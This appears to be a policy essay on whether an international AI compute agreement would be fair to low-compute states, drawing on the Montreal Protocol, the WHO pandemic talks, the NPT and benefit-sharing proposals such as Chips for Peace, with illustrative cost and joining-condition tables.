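Rawls himself did not apply his principle between states. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he held that rich societies must help poor ones until they can support decent institutions, but owe them no further redistribution. Charles Beitz had argued twenty years earlier that global trade ties countries closely enough for Rawls's principle to apply between them. Robert Nozick rejected principles of this kind and thought any distribution was just if people had acquired and exchanged their property fairly. His view gives no grounds to object to Google owning millions of chips, but it does count against a government that stops Nvidia from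 selling chips to a willing buyer in São Paulo.

Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, draw on Rawls and on legal scholars who trace much of international law to the interests of colonial powers. They argue that closing the AI divide is a legal duty rather than charity. They base this on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose members promise international cooperation in Article 2(1) and recognise a right to benefit from scientific progress in Article 15. But the covenant does not specify how much any state owes, and the United States, where most of the compute is, signed it in 1977 and never ratified it.

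They also propose judging a rule by who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in the standards, and whether the rule builds capacity in poorer countries. The EU's threshold does well on costs, which fall mainly on American developers, but it gives people outside Europe little voice. The American licence rule does badly on both, because Brazilian and Malaysian companies bear much of the cost of a policy made in Washington. Neither rule builds any capacity abroad.

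Some African governments base a different claim on what their countries contribute. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt, and that South Africa's foreign minister tied Africa's stake in the rules to its minerals. This argument gives Congo a stronger claim than Rawls's principle might, but it gives Fiji no claim.

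### Where low-compute states disagree

Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the Group of 77 at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) measures success by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. The delegation briefly endorsed safe and trustworthy AI but did not mention catastrophic risk, compute thresholds or export controls.

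BRICS and the African Union have similar priorities. BRICS foreign ministers called in 2025 for AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation by developing countries, and for equitable access to resources, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists AI's benefits and Africa's own capabilities ahead of reducing risks among its five priorities.

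These documents are weak evidence about what any one government thinks of catastrophic risk. The Group of 77 has 134 members and speaks by consensus, so a subject that divides them tends to drop out of the text. The speeches that governments made in their own names in September 2026 show much more disagreement:

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | Refuses to give up its technological future to "paranoia" |
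| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm, and tax incentives for AI companies |
| Pakistan | Open to slowing the frontier, but not to "gatekeeping" |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has helped to shape |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI, soon |
| Finland and Norway | Testing before release, independent evaluation and perhaps an international institution |

The Finnish and Norwegian appeal also came from states without a frontier developer. Leaders from 20 countries, including Iceland, Estonia and Latvia, backed it at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Those three countries are rich and have little compute, so a lack of compute alone does not make a government put access first. Poverty seems to matter more, but not always. For example, Podar and colleagues, whose signatories include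 advocates from Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh, ask for AI safety institutes in developing countries and a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons.

A government can take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still reasonably put access first. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. There is no agreed probability of catastrophe, and Nigeria's own restraint would hardly change it. A Nigerian minister with limited time at the UN may achieve more by asking for chips and electricity than by asking Washington to be careful.

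Giving these states a vote would therefore not necessarily make the limits stricter. On the simple model of risk, people who gain little from AI should want more caution, but Nigerians and Argentinians expect to gain a great deal. Their governments might vote with the companies that want looser limits.

However, access and safety conflict less than the speeches suggest. A high ceiling on training compute would not affect the projects Nigeria is likely to want, whereas a chip licence requirement could delay all of them. Nigeria could consistently support the ceiling and oppose the licence requirement.

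Cai and Guan sort developing countries into types, which help predict which objections each would raise. Most members of the African Union put development first. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want technological and regulatory autonomy, and are the most likely to object to unequal rules and a frozen ranking. The Southeast Asian states balance outside rules against one another. The Pacific and Caribbean islands work mainly through regional and UN bodies, where complaints about having no say carry the most weight. Cai and Guan do not expect these groups to form a lasting bloc, and think cooperation is more likely on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services.

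## Whether an agreement needs these states

A compute agreement could be unfair and still work. If the United States and China could stop dangerous training runs by themselves, their negotiators could listen to Barbados and Pakistan and change nothing. But any governments the agreement needed in order to work could ask for something in return for joining.

### The case for a few states

The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, their companies have trained nearly all of the largest models, and any other country trying to catch up would depend on a few suppliers. A handful of governments could therefore restrict nearly all frontier training.

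Small groups of states also tend to reach agreement faster. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on long-range missiles in November 1969 and signed their first agreements in May 1972. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and five years later the agreement is still unfinished. The pandemic talks cover more subjects, so the number of states does not explain all of the delay.

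Delay would make a pause on AI training harder to keep, because chips would continue to accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop frontier training while their stocks of chips keep growing. In its worked example, each country values the pause at 2.5 units and an unrestrained race at 1.0, so the pause is worthwhile only if monitoring costs each country no more than 1.5. As chips accumulate, a country that cheated could catch up sooner, so inspectors would have to look more often to deter cheating. Monitoring costs each country about 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24, and the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months. The values are invented, but the example shows why two governments might not want to wait for 190 others.

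Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions if these offers failed. The *Summary* of the draft agreement by their institute, MIRI, adds that signatories would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against work on superintelligence in other countries. If nothing else worked, states could use narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved.

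A few governments could also bind the others without asking them to sign. In April 2004 the 15 members of the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The Council could impose a training ceiling in the same way, with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

This assumes that the United States and China want a limit. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rivals cooperate against a serious enough threat, citing the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. The comparison holds only if leaders see superintelligence as an equally serious threat, and President Trump does not.

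### Why two may not be enough

Scher and colleagues do not think a deal between two states would last on its own. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. They argue for a small council with worldwide enforcement, which would still depend heavily on other governments.

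Other states become more important as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train today, and that this figure falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose also that a state outside the agreement could spend a year on one training run, with its chips in use half the time.

| Cluster outside the agreement | Largest one-year run | Time until that is enough |
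|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.9 years |
| 18,000 H100s | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.7 years |

A ban on research into more efficient training would lengthen these times if states outside the agreement could not do the research themselves, while buying more chips would shorten them. On these assumptions, a country with no cluster poses no danger by itself for years, but one with a national compute pool the size of India's could undermine the agreement within one parliamentary term.

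Chips can also pass through states that train no models. India's pool equals less than 3% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have brought into China. A coalition could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, but it would still need customs officers in places such as Malaysia to stop smugglers from supplying them. It would also need host governments to search for small clusters, which satellites cannot find.

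A developer facing a ban at home might move its work to a state outside the agreement. This is less of a problem while American companies own most of the chips abroad, because American law can apply to those companies. The problem would grow if locally owned clusters did. Any state, whether or not it signed, could also keep running models that people have already downloaded.

### Which states have leverage

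A government has leverage when it can withhold something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Most low-compute states have few such things.

| What a state could withhold | Examples | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the machines to make them | Taiwan, Netherlands | Both depend on the United States for security |
| Control over chips in transit | Malaysia, Singapore | Exporters can stop selling to them |
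| Sites and electricity | Malaysia, United Arab Emirates | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Minerals and gases | Democratic Republic of Congo, Qatar | Stockpiles and other suppliers |
| Customers | India, Brazil | Their own firms would lose the services |
| Votes and public support | Kenya, Fiji | UN resolutions on AI do not bind |

Congo has shown that a mineral producer can move a world market. It mined about three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024, suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the suspension with quotas that October. Cobalt prices more than doubled during 2025. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and a data centre could use batteries without it. Qatar, which produced about a third of the world's helium in 2024, has a more direct link to chipmaking, because factories use helium to cool silicon wafers. But a cut in helium supply would hurt the whole electronics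 industry long before it changed the terms of an AI treaty.

Malaysia is in a stronger position than its rank in AI suggests because it has sites and electricity for data centres, and its officials can make smuggling easier or harder. But it would be awkward for Malaysia to threaten openly to police chips badly, and Washington responded in November 2026 with a licence requirement.

Rivalry between the large powers gives other states more room to bargain. An essay from the research organisation Forethought advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain with the United States, which needs their help to beat China. Saudi Arabia did something similar when it invested in Zhipu AI. A joint American and Chinese agreement would remove much of this leverage, because neither power would need to outbid the other. The coalition that Scher and colleagues want could therefore recruit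 smaller states more easily than either power can now, and would have less reason to pay them.

### A joining condition

A government that weighs only its own country's interests would join an agreement if:

(fall in the probability of catastrophe caused by its joining × harm it would suffer) + benefits received + penalties avoided > cost of compliance

The probability in the first term covers only the difference that one state's membership makes. Suppose full compliance everywhere would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years by 5 percentage points, each state contributed to that reduction in proportion to its share of the world's compute, and a catastrophe would cost each country ten years of economic output. The output figures below are rough current values, and the shares and compliance costs are assumptions.

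| State | Ten years of output | Share of compute | Value of its own effect on risk | Cost of compliance | Benefits and avoided penalties needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | $60 billion | 0.00001% | $300 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Kenya | $1.3 trillion | 0.001% | $650,000 | $20 million | $19 million |
| Malaysia | $4.5 trillion | 2% | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | $5.5 billion |
| India | $40 trillion | 1% | $20 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion |
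| United States | $300 trillion | 70% | $10.5 trillion | $5 trillion | None |

Kenya would gain $65 billion from the agreement (5% of $1.3 trillion), but it would get almost all of that even if it didn't join. Joining would lower the risk by an amount worth only $650,000 to Kenya, far less than the cost of registering clusters and receiving inspectors. If Kenyans counted the harm as 20 times greater, because a catastrophe might kill most of them, joining would be worth $13 million, still less than the cost. A Kenyan minister who took the danger very seriously could therefore reasonably decline to sign unless other states offered Kenya something or threatened it.

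In Gan's example, an agreement between two rivals at the frontier gives each 0.9 units from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. But signing would do little to lower the risk Kenya faces, and Kenya has no frontier development costs to save.

Persuading the smallest states would cost little. Kenya's $19 million is about the price of 620 H100s. At that price, persuading 150 states would cost about $2.9 billion, a small sum for companies that own millions of chips. Denying chips and cloud services to states that stay out might persuade them without any payment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for both approaches, including one for an international body that would certify states' AI rules and require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

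The proportional assumption is too simple for a transit state. If chips passed through Malaysia to a secret project, Malaysia could affect risk far more than its share of compute implies. The coalition would therefore have a reason to offer it more than it would offer a country with as many chips but no chip trade.

Signing is also easier than complying. A government that has signed can keep the benefits, avoid the penalties and skip the work until someone notices. It will comply only if:

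probability of being caught × (benefits + penalties avoided) > cost of compliance

If Kenya had $30 million at stake and compliance cost $20 million, inspectors would have to catch a breach at least two times in three to deter it. Few inspectorates would put that much effort into a country with a few hundred chips. A coalition could therefore recruit many states cheaply and end up with members that do very little.

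### The Montreal Protocol: joining after a fund

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case of poorer states holding out and then joining. Its drafters gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals but promised them little money. China and India stayed out at first. According to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, both insisted that rich countries pay the extra costs. Developed countries, with less than a quarter of the world's people, used 88% of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. Indian officials also feared depending on foreign companies for the substitutes.

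The Montreal Protocol's members could have carried on without China and India for a while. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) states that the 60 existing parties accounted for over 90% of production and consumption. But China had 12 CFC factories and India had four, and demand was growing quickly in both. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level. The existing parties needed the newcomers because of their expected growth, which is also the strongest reason to want India in a compute agreement.

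At the London meeting the parties agreed to set up a fund. UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* gave it $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers became parties. The Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend joining.

Neither India nor China joined at once. In August 1990 the Indian government told the upper house of its parliament that it had not signed, and that the fund was expected to cover the costs of switching technology (Rajya Sabha 1990). China announced in June 1991 that it would join, and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard 1991). India joined in June 1992, and by that December the fund stood at $240 million.

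India and China also had trade reasons to join. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and Pfluger concludes that the threat of trade sanctions helped persuade India, while China wanted to protect its exports. The London meeting raised the benefits of joining, while the penalties for staying out remained. India stayed in the protocol, but Indian critics kept complaining that it was unfair. By 1997 the fund had approved about $24 million for India over four years, against an estimated net cost of $1.6 billion, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*. The estimate covered the whole phase-out, which had more than a decade left, so the gap between the two figures overstates the shortfall.

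India and China could hold out on joining the Montreal Protocol because they had CFC factories. States with no CFC industry had nothing comparable to withhold, and states with no data centres are in the same position now.

### The pandemic agreement: samples for vaccines

States with few laboratories or drug companies have more to bargain with in public health, because a new virus may appear on their territory. In early 2007 Indonesia was withholding H5N1 bird flu samples from the WHO to protest that foreign companies were using them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework that linked sharing flu viruses to receiving a share of the resulting products.

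The current dispute is about extending that exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Under its Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO in an emergency, at least half as a donation. In return, states would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex that settles the details.

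The negotiators have already missed one deadline. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that in December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would require anyone who received samples to share the benefits. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that full obligations from the earliest stage would slow research and push users to get samples elsewhere. In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. The African states then proposed a network that would let each country keep control of its own samples and raw data, while the EU proposed linking existing laboratories and databases under common rules.

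In September the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan 2026: *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). That month's round ended without consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan 2026: *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After another round in November, members still aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO 2026: *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

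An equity dispute has therefore delayed the treaty by at least two years, although no state voted against it. The developing countries wanted the agreement, and most had voted for it. They held out over the annex because their own contribution was specified while the benefits were vague, and because many had waited months longer than rich countries for Covid-19 vaccines. Negotiators from the same governments would see the same problem in a compute agreement that offered "access to AI infrastructure" without amounts or dates.

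These states may have less leverage than it seems. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding virus samples is unreliable because companies may be able to get the same virus from another country. He prefers to make benefit sharing a condition of approving and selling the product, where governments have more power over manufacturers. Brazil or India could do the same with AI by making market access depend on what a developer offers locally, but Fiji could not do this alone.

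### Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Few governments have permanently refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it is openly unequal. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), 191 states have joined, more than have joined any other arms limitation treaty. That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose legal status under the treaty remains in dispute.

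India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three had enemies nearby and built nuclear weapons, so the treaty's unequal rules were not their only reason for staying out. South Sudan, independent since 2011, had not joined by 2025 either, but its absence drew little attention.

Argentina and Brazil are better evidence that unequal rules can matter by themselves. Neither faced a nuclear threat, both had nuclear programmes, and both rejected the treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades. They joined in 1995 and 1998, after returning to civilian government and agreeing to inspect each other's sites. The treaty's terms were the same, but by then both countries valued staying out less and wanted foreign technology and trade more.

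Penalties for staying out can also weaken over time. India lost most of its access to foreign nuclear supplies after its 1974 test. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export ban, and India gained civilian nuclear trade without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then India's market and its value as a partner against China mattered more to Washington than the rule did. If India stayed outside a compute agreement, its government might expect a similar exemption eventually.

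### Refusal, weak compliance or protest

Complaints that an agreement is unfair have led states to refuse outright mainly when they could build the technology, would give up something valuable by signing and could live with the penalties. India is the clearest candidate to refuse a compute ceiling of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are possible candidates, though the two Gulf states depend heavily on American chips. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, all four would give up little by signing, and they would find it hard to justify refusal to their own companies if it meant losing chip supplies.

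The remedy also depends on the type of complaint. China objected to the Montreal Protocol largely because of its cost, and a fund resolved that objection. The countries demanding contracts in the pandemic talks doubt that rich countries will keep their promises, so a larger promise would not be enough. Resolving an objection to having no vote, or to American and Chinese inspectors approving other countries' training runs, would require changing the rules.

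States that host or trade chips, or that have too few officials to enforce the rules, are more likely to comply weakly than to refuse. By 2016, twelve years after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, 17 states had not sent a first report on how they were carrying it out. Many were small or poor, and a lack of staff probably explains the missing reports better than resentment does. Malaysia has both problems with the American chip rule, because its import records are poor and it had no part in writing the rule. A sense of unfairness makes it easier for a minister to leave enforcement half done, especially when the businesses that would lose money employ voters.

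Most low-compute states would probably sign an agreement and still protest. At the London meeting in 1990, the delegate of Trinidad and Tobago, already a party to the Montreal Protocol, said that small islands were especially exposed to environmental change and asked for explicit representation in the protocol's decision-making bodies. His country remained a member. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, in part out of frustration with the slow pace of disarmament, without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kenya and Fiji could likewise accept a high training ceiling while protesting, since complying would require little of them.

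Protest can still have consequences later. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the agreement would have to ask these governments for more inspections and tighter limits, and they could refuse each new request. By then some of them might have clusters worth inspecting, and they would want more in return for cooperating than they would have at the start.

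## Sharing benefits, compute or power

A government could ask for several kinds of benefit in return for joining an agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the possible benefits into resources for building AI (such as chips, data and engineers), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money that AI earns. A government could also ask for a say in decisions, which the AI powers would find harder to give.

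### What each offer would mend

| Offer | Voice | Access | Means to check others | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No | Yes, if someone will sell | Some, if it pays for analysts | Only if the payment has conditions |
| Cloud credits | No | Yes, until they run out | Some, for testing models | Only if the credits have conditions |
| Chips on its soil | No | Yes, and hard to withdraw | Some, for testing models | Yes, because the state has chips to declare |
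| Access to models | No | To models, not compute | Little | Few |
| Training and staff | Indirectly | Not alone | Yes, if inspectors share their data | Makes them easier to carry out |
| A share in decisions | Yes | Not alone | Only if it includes the evidence | Yes |

Money is the most flexible offer, because a government can spend it on power lines if those matter more than chips. But it does not help an Egyptian firm that has the money but lacks the American licence it needs to buy chips.

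Access to models is the cheapest offer, and some of it may happen without any agreement. Dennis and colleagues note that the leading chatbots were already available in most countries and that prices were falling quickly. The price could still be too high for poor people. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Quality is another problem. A November 2026 brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found large performance gaps in many under-represented languages. In some of them, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily.

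Training people does most to help a state check on others, because a ministry can do little with an inspection report if none of its staff can understand it. But the people trained may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

Most of these offers benefit the recipient without much changing the balance of power between it and the giver. Power sharing does change that balance, because a veto over training runs, or a copy of a frontier model that the recipient can run itself, would let it act against the giver's wishes. Whether an offer shares benefits or power depends partly on its scale. A thousand chips would benefit Malawi without giving it much power, unlike a million in Saudi Arabia.

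Whether a state should want benefits, compute or power depends partly on what it gives up. Kenya loses little under a high ceiling on training compute, so cloud credits might be fair compensation. India would lose a great deal under a low ceiling, and credits that Washington could cancel would be poor compensation for a lasting promise to stay under it. India would therefore have good reason to insist on a share in decisions.

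### Chips for Peace

The best-known plan for trading benefits against safety rules comes from Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes his title from "Atoms for Peace", the speech that President Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision, and the IAEA grew out of the idea. O'Keefe's version has three commitments:

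1. Members regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks.
2. The members that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
3. Members act together to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

The commitments support each other, because sharing compensates states for the cost of regulation and export controls give them a reason to join and stay. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, since they contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, but most states that accepted the terms could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit only democracies. He expects the arrangement would be much weaker without China if China succeeded in building its own chip industry.

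A central body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Experts from the body would inspect members, and members would review one another. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips and models.

O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to take the lead in deciding which benefits would attract them, and to help shape the whole agreement from the start. The options he lists include subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity for running them, training, and cash. He concedes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's sharing programmes fell short of their promises.

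The plan would do most for low-compute states' access and would give them real duties, but its effect on their voice is less certain. One of O'Keefe's models for standard-setting is the Financial Action Task Force, where about 40 members write rules against money laundering that more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow. He also expects the most influential members to police the rules with their own intelligence services and prosecutors.

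O'Keefe wrote in July 2024, when the US government was still promoting international work on AI safety. By December 2026 it had kept the export controls and was opposing global rules, so low-compute states faced something like the controls on nonmembers that O'Keefe proposed, without the benefit sharing.

### Who controls the sharing

*Chips for Peace* presents benefit sharing partly as a way for the United States to compete with Chinese development programmes. Critics see this as the main weakness of such plans. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing has become an instrument of rivalry between the United States and China, much like foreign aid, and is likely to leave recipients dependent on one or the other. They point to global health, where poorer countries supplied genetic material but seldom got a fair share of the resulting products.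 They suggest looking for champions with bargaining power, such as India, OpenAI's second-largest market.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises a similar concern that clubs of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between members and non-members. It cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

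Recipients could buy compute together. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) reports that Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio proposed a "Gavi for AI" at a UN internet governance meeting in June 2025, referring to the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Steibel described one group that handles the money, another that decides what to buy and a third that decides who gets it. No single donor would choose the recipients. The comparison with vaccines is weaker on supply. An OpenAI representative on the same panel said that everyone needs more compute. A chip maker that can already sell everything it makes has little reason to give poor countries a discount.

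*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes using public computing centres with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries. Development banks would share the cost, and independent reviewers would decide who qualifies using published criteria. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use that would raise revenue for countries with or without chips. Because the tax would be collected where the users are, governments would not have to depend on donors, but a country with few users would collect little.

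### Chips that can be kept and services that can be cut off

Sharing can spread the capability that an agreement is meant to control. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. O'Keefe sees the same danger in AI, since a state could accept chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them.

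The danger of sharing chips depends on how many are shared. On the assumptions used earlier, it would be about six years before 1,000 H100s could train a dangerous model within a year. Small gifts of hardware are therefore safe for now, but a treaty that promised them permanently would need a way to monitor the chips later.

The giver can avoid this problem by sharing a service instead of hardware. With cloud accounts or paid access to models, the chips stay where they are and the provider can close an account at any time. The recipient therefore risks losing access. In 2026 the US government restricted access to advanced American models and later lifted the restrictions. The episode prompted calls in India to speed up work on domestic AI.

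The same feature that protects the giver makes the recipient insecure, so no design can fully satisfy both. Several measures would narrow the gap:

- Donors could pay several years of rental into a fund in advance, so that a new government could not stop the money.
- Contracts could require long notice before a provider ends the service.
- Users could keep their software portable, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends, and move to another provider.
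- Developers could build on models that anyone may download, which nobody can recall.

The last option already works at small scale. Countries can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented compute and carefully prepared local data, according to the UN panel's brief as reported in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This adds little danger because those models are already public. But it would not give countries access to the best models, which companies mostly keep private.

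### Conditions and bargaining power

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker states into policies against their own interests. They add that this influence is a drawback for those who want poorer countries to be independent, but may be an advantage for those who want allies.

Conditions alone don't make an agreement coercive, since any trade of benefits for promises has them. It matters more whether refusing would leave a state worse off than it is now. Kenya can buy AI chips today without an American licence. If a new club cut off supplies to all non-members, Kenya would be joining partly to keep the access it already had, so the club's offer would be closer to a threat. An Egyptian firm already needs a licence, so getting chips in exchange for inspections would leave it better off.

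It also matters whether the conditions relate to the offer. Inspections of the donated chips clearly do, but a demand for support in a UN vote does not. Dennis and colleagues think leading states may well ask for diplomatic support on AI and other subjects. A treaty could limit conditions to safety and security and let an independent panel decide whether a recipient had broken them. The donors would have to accept the panel's rulings, which the United States has refused to do in trade disputes over security.

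Another objection is that payments for joining go to the states with the most leverage. Malaysia could ask for billions because it can disrupt the chip trade, while Malawi, which is much poorer, has no such leverage. The payments might also encourage a government to start a large AI programme so that others would pay it to stop.

Separate budgets would solve part of this. One could compensate states for the measured cost of compliance, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did by paying the extra cost of giving up certain chemicals. Another could go to the poorest states whether or not an agreement needs their participation. This second budget would be closer to ordinary aid, which rich countries have often underfunded. In 2023, only five of 31 met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income. The AI powers would have a clear reason to fund compliance, but their reason to fund the second budget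 would be mainly moral.

### Pledges and delivery, 2025–2026

The largest sums announced for low-compute states were mostly targets.

| Offer | Amount | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Africa-wide AI fund | $60 billion | An African summit resolved to create it in 2025 |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | Proposal and fundraising target |
| African Development Bank and UN Development Programme | $1 billion sought | Work starting in five countries, October 2026 |
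| American partnership on inclusive AI | $100 million | Pledged in 2024 |
| Canadian and British "equal compute network" | $10 million | Committed by 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion | Pool of about 18,000 GPUs in use |

The UN proposal, set out in the Secretary-General's July 2025 report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, sorts countries into five tiers of readiness and would spend the money mainly on the lowest. Over two to four years, the fund would help these countries obtain a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the steering committee, giving low-compute states a small share of power over the fund.

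All contributions would be voluntary. The report suggests that technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, and that donors could issue bonds against their future pledges, as they have done for vaccines. It warns that several recent announcements of AI funding by governments and others did not identify a clear source of money. Even if the African fund covered every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, many of them small islands, might still get nothing from the programmes announced by then.

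Soon afterwards, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that he would begin consultations on setting up the fund, according to the United Nations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he gave a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). The United Nations' progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists the task as completed, but that was only to submit the report on financing.

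*AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have gone further by choosing where to start. They hope to "mobilise" the $1 billion, a term that development banks usually apply to loans and private investment as well as their own money.

Training programmes need less money and may be easier to deliver. By February 2026, 14 countries had named institutions to join a UN network for AI capacity building, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They included Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, as well as China and India. In 2024 China promised to hold ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2026 it launched its World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing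 Nations* (Mills, 2026). Membership could give countries a seat in a new body, but the organization is too new to show whether they will also get chips.

American programmes are designed mainly to sell American products. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023 the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI technology. That amount would buy fewer than 260 H100s at the 2025 price. The US also closed its main aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, which makes a large American gift of compute less likely.

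Most public compute already in use is national. India's government sets the price of its pool and subsidises Indian users, so a Malawian start-up does not benefit. The closest to a regional scheme is South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, which, according to Brookings, allocates time to researchers across southern Africa. The centre is a working version of what the UN proposes, because it is publicly owned and pools demand from several countries, but South Africa controls it.

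### What 1,000 rented chips would cost

Malawi is a low-income country of about 22 million people with an annual output of roughly $11 billion. The yearly cost of renting 1,000 H100s for it would be:

cost = 1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × price per chip-hour

The World Bank's price of $98 an hour for a machine with eight H100s comes to $12.25 an hour per chip. Amazon cut that price by about 44% in June 2025. Companies that specialise in renting AI chips charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour per chip in 2025, and prices change with demand.

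| Price per chip-hour | Yearly cost | Cost per Malawian |
|---|---|---|
| $12.25 (World Bank's figure for Amazon) | $107 million | $4.90 |
| $6.90 (Amazon after the cut) | $60 million | $2.70 |
| $2.50 (specialist company) | $22 million | $1.00 |

The highest price is almost 1% of Malawi's annual output, more than its finance minister could justify. The lowest is about 0.2%, which is still a lot for a poor government but small for a donor. Thirty engineers at $60,000 each would add $1.8 million.

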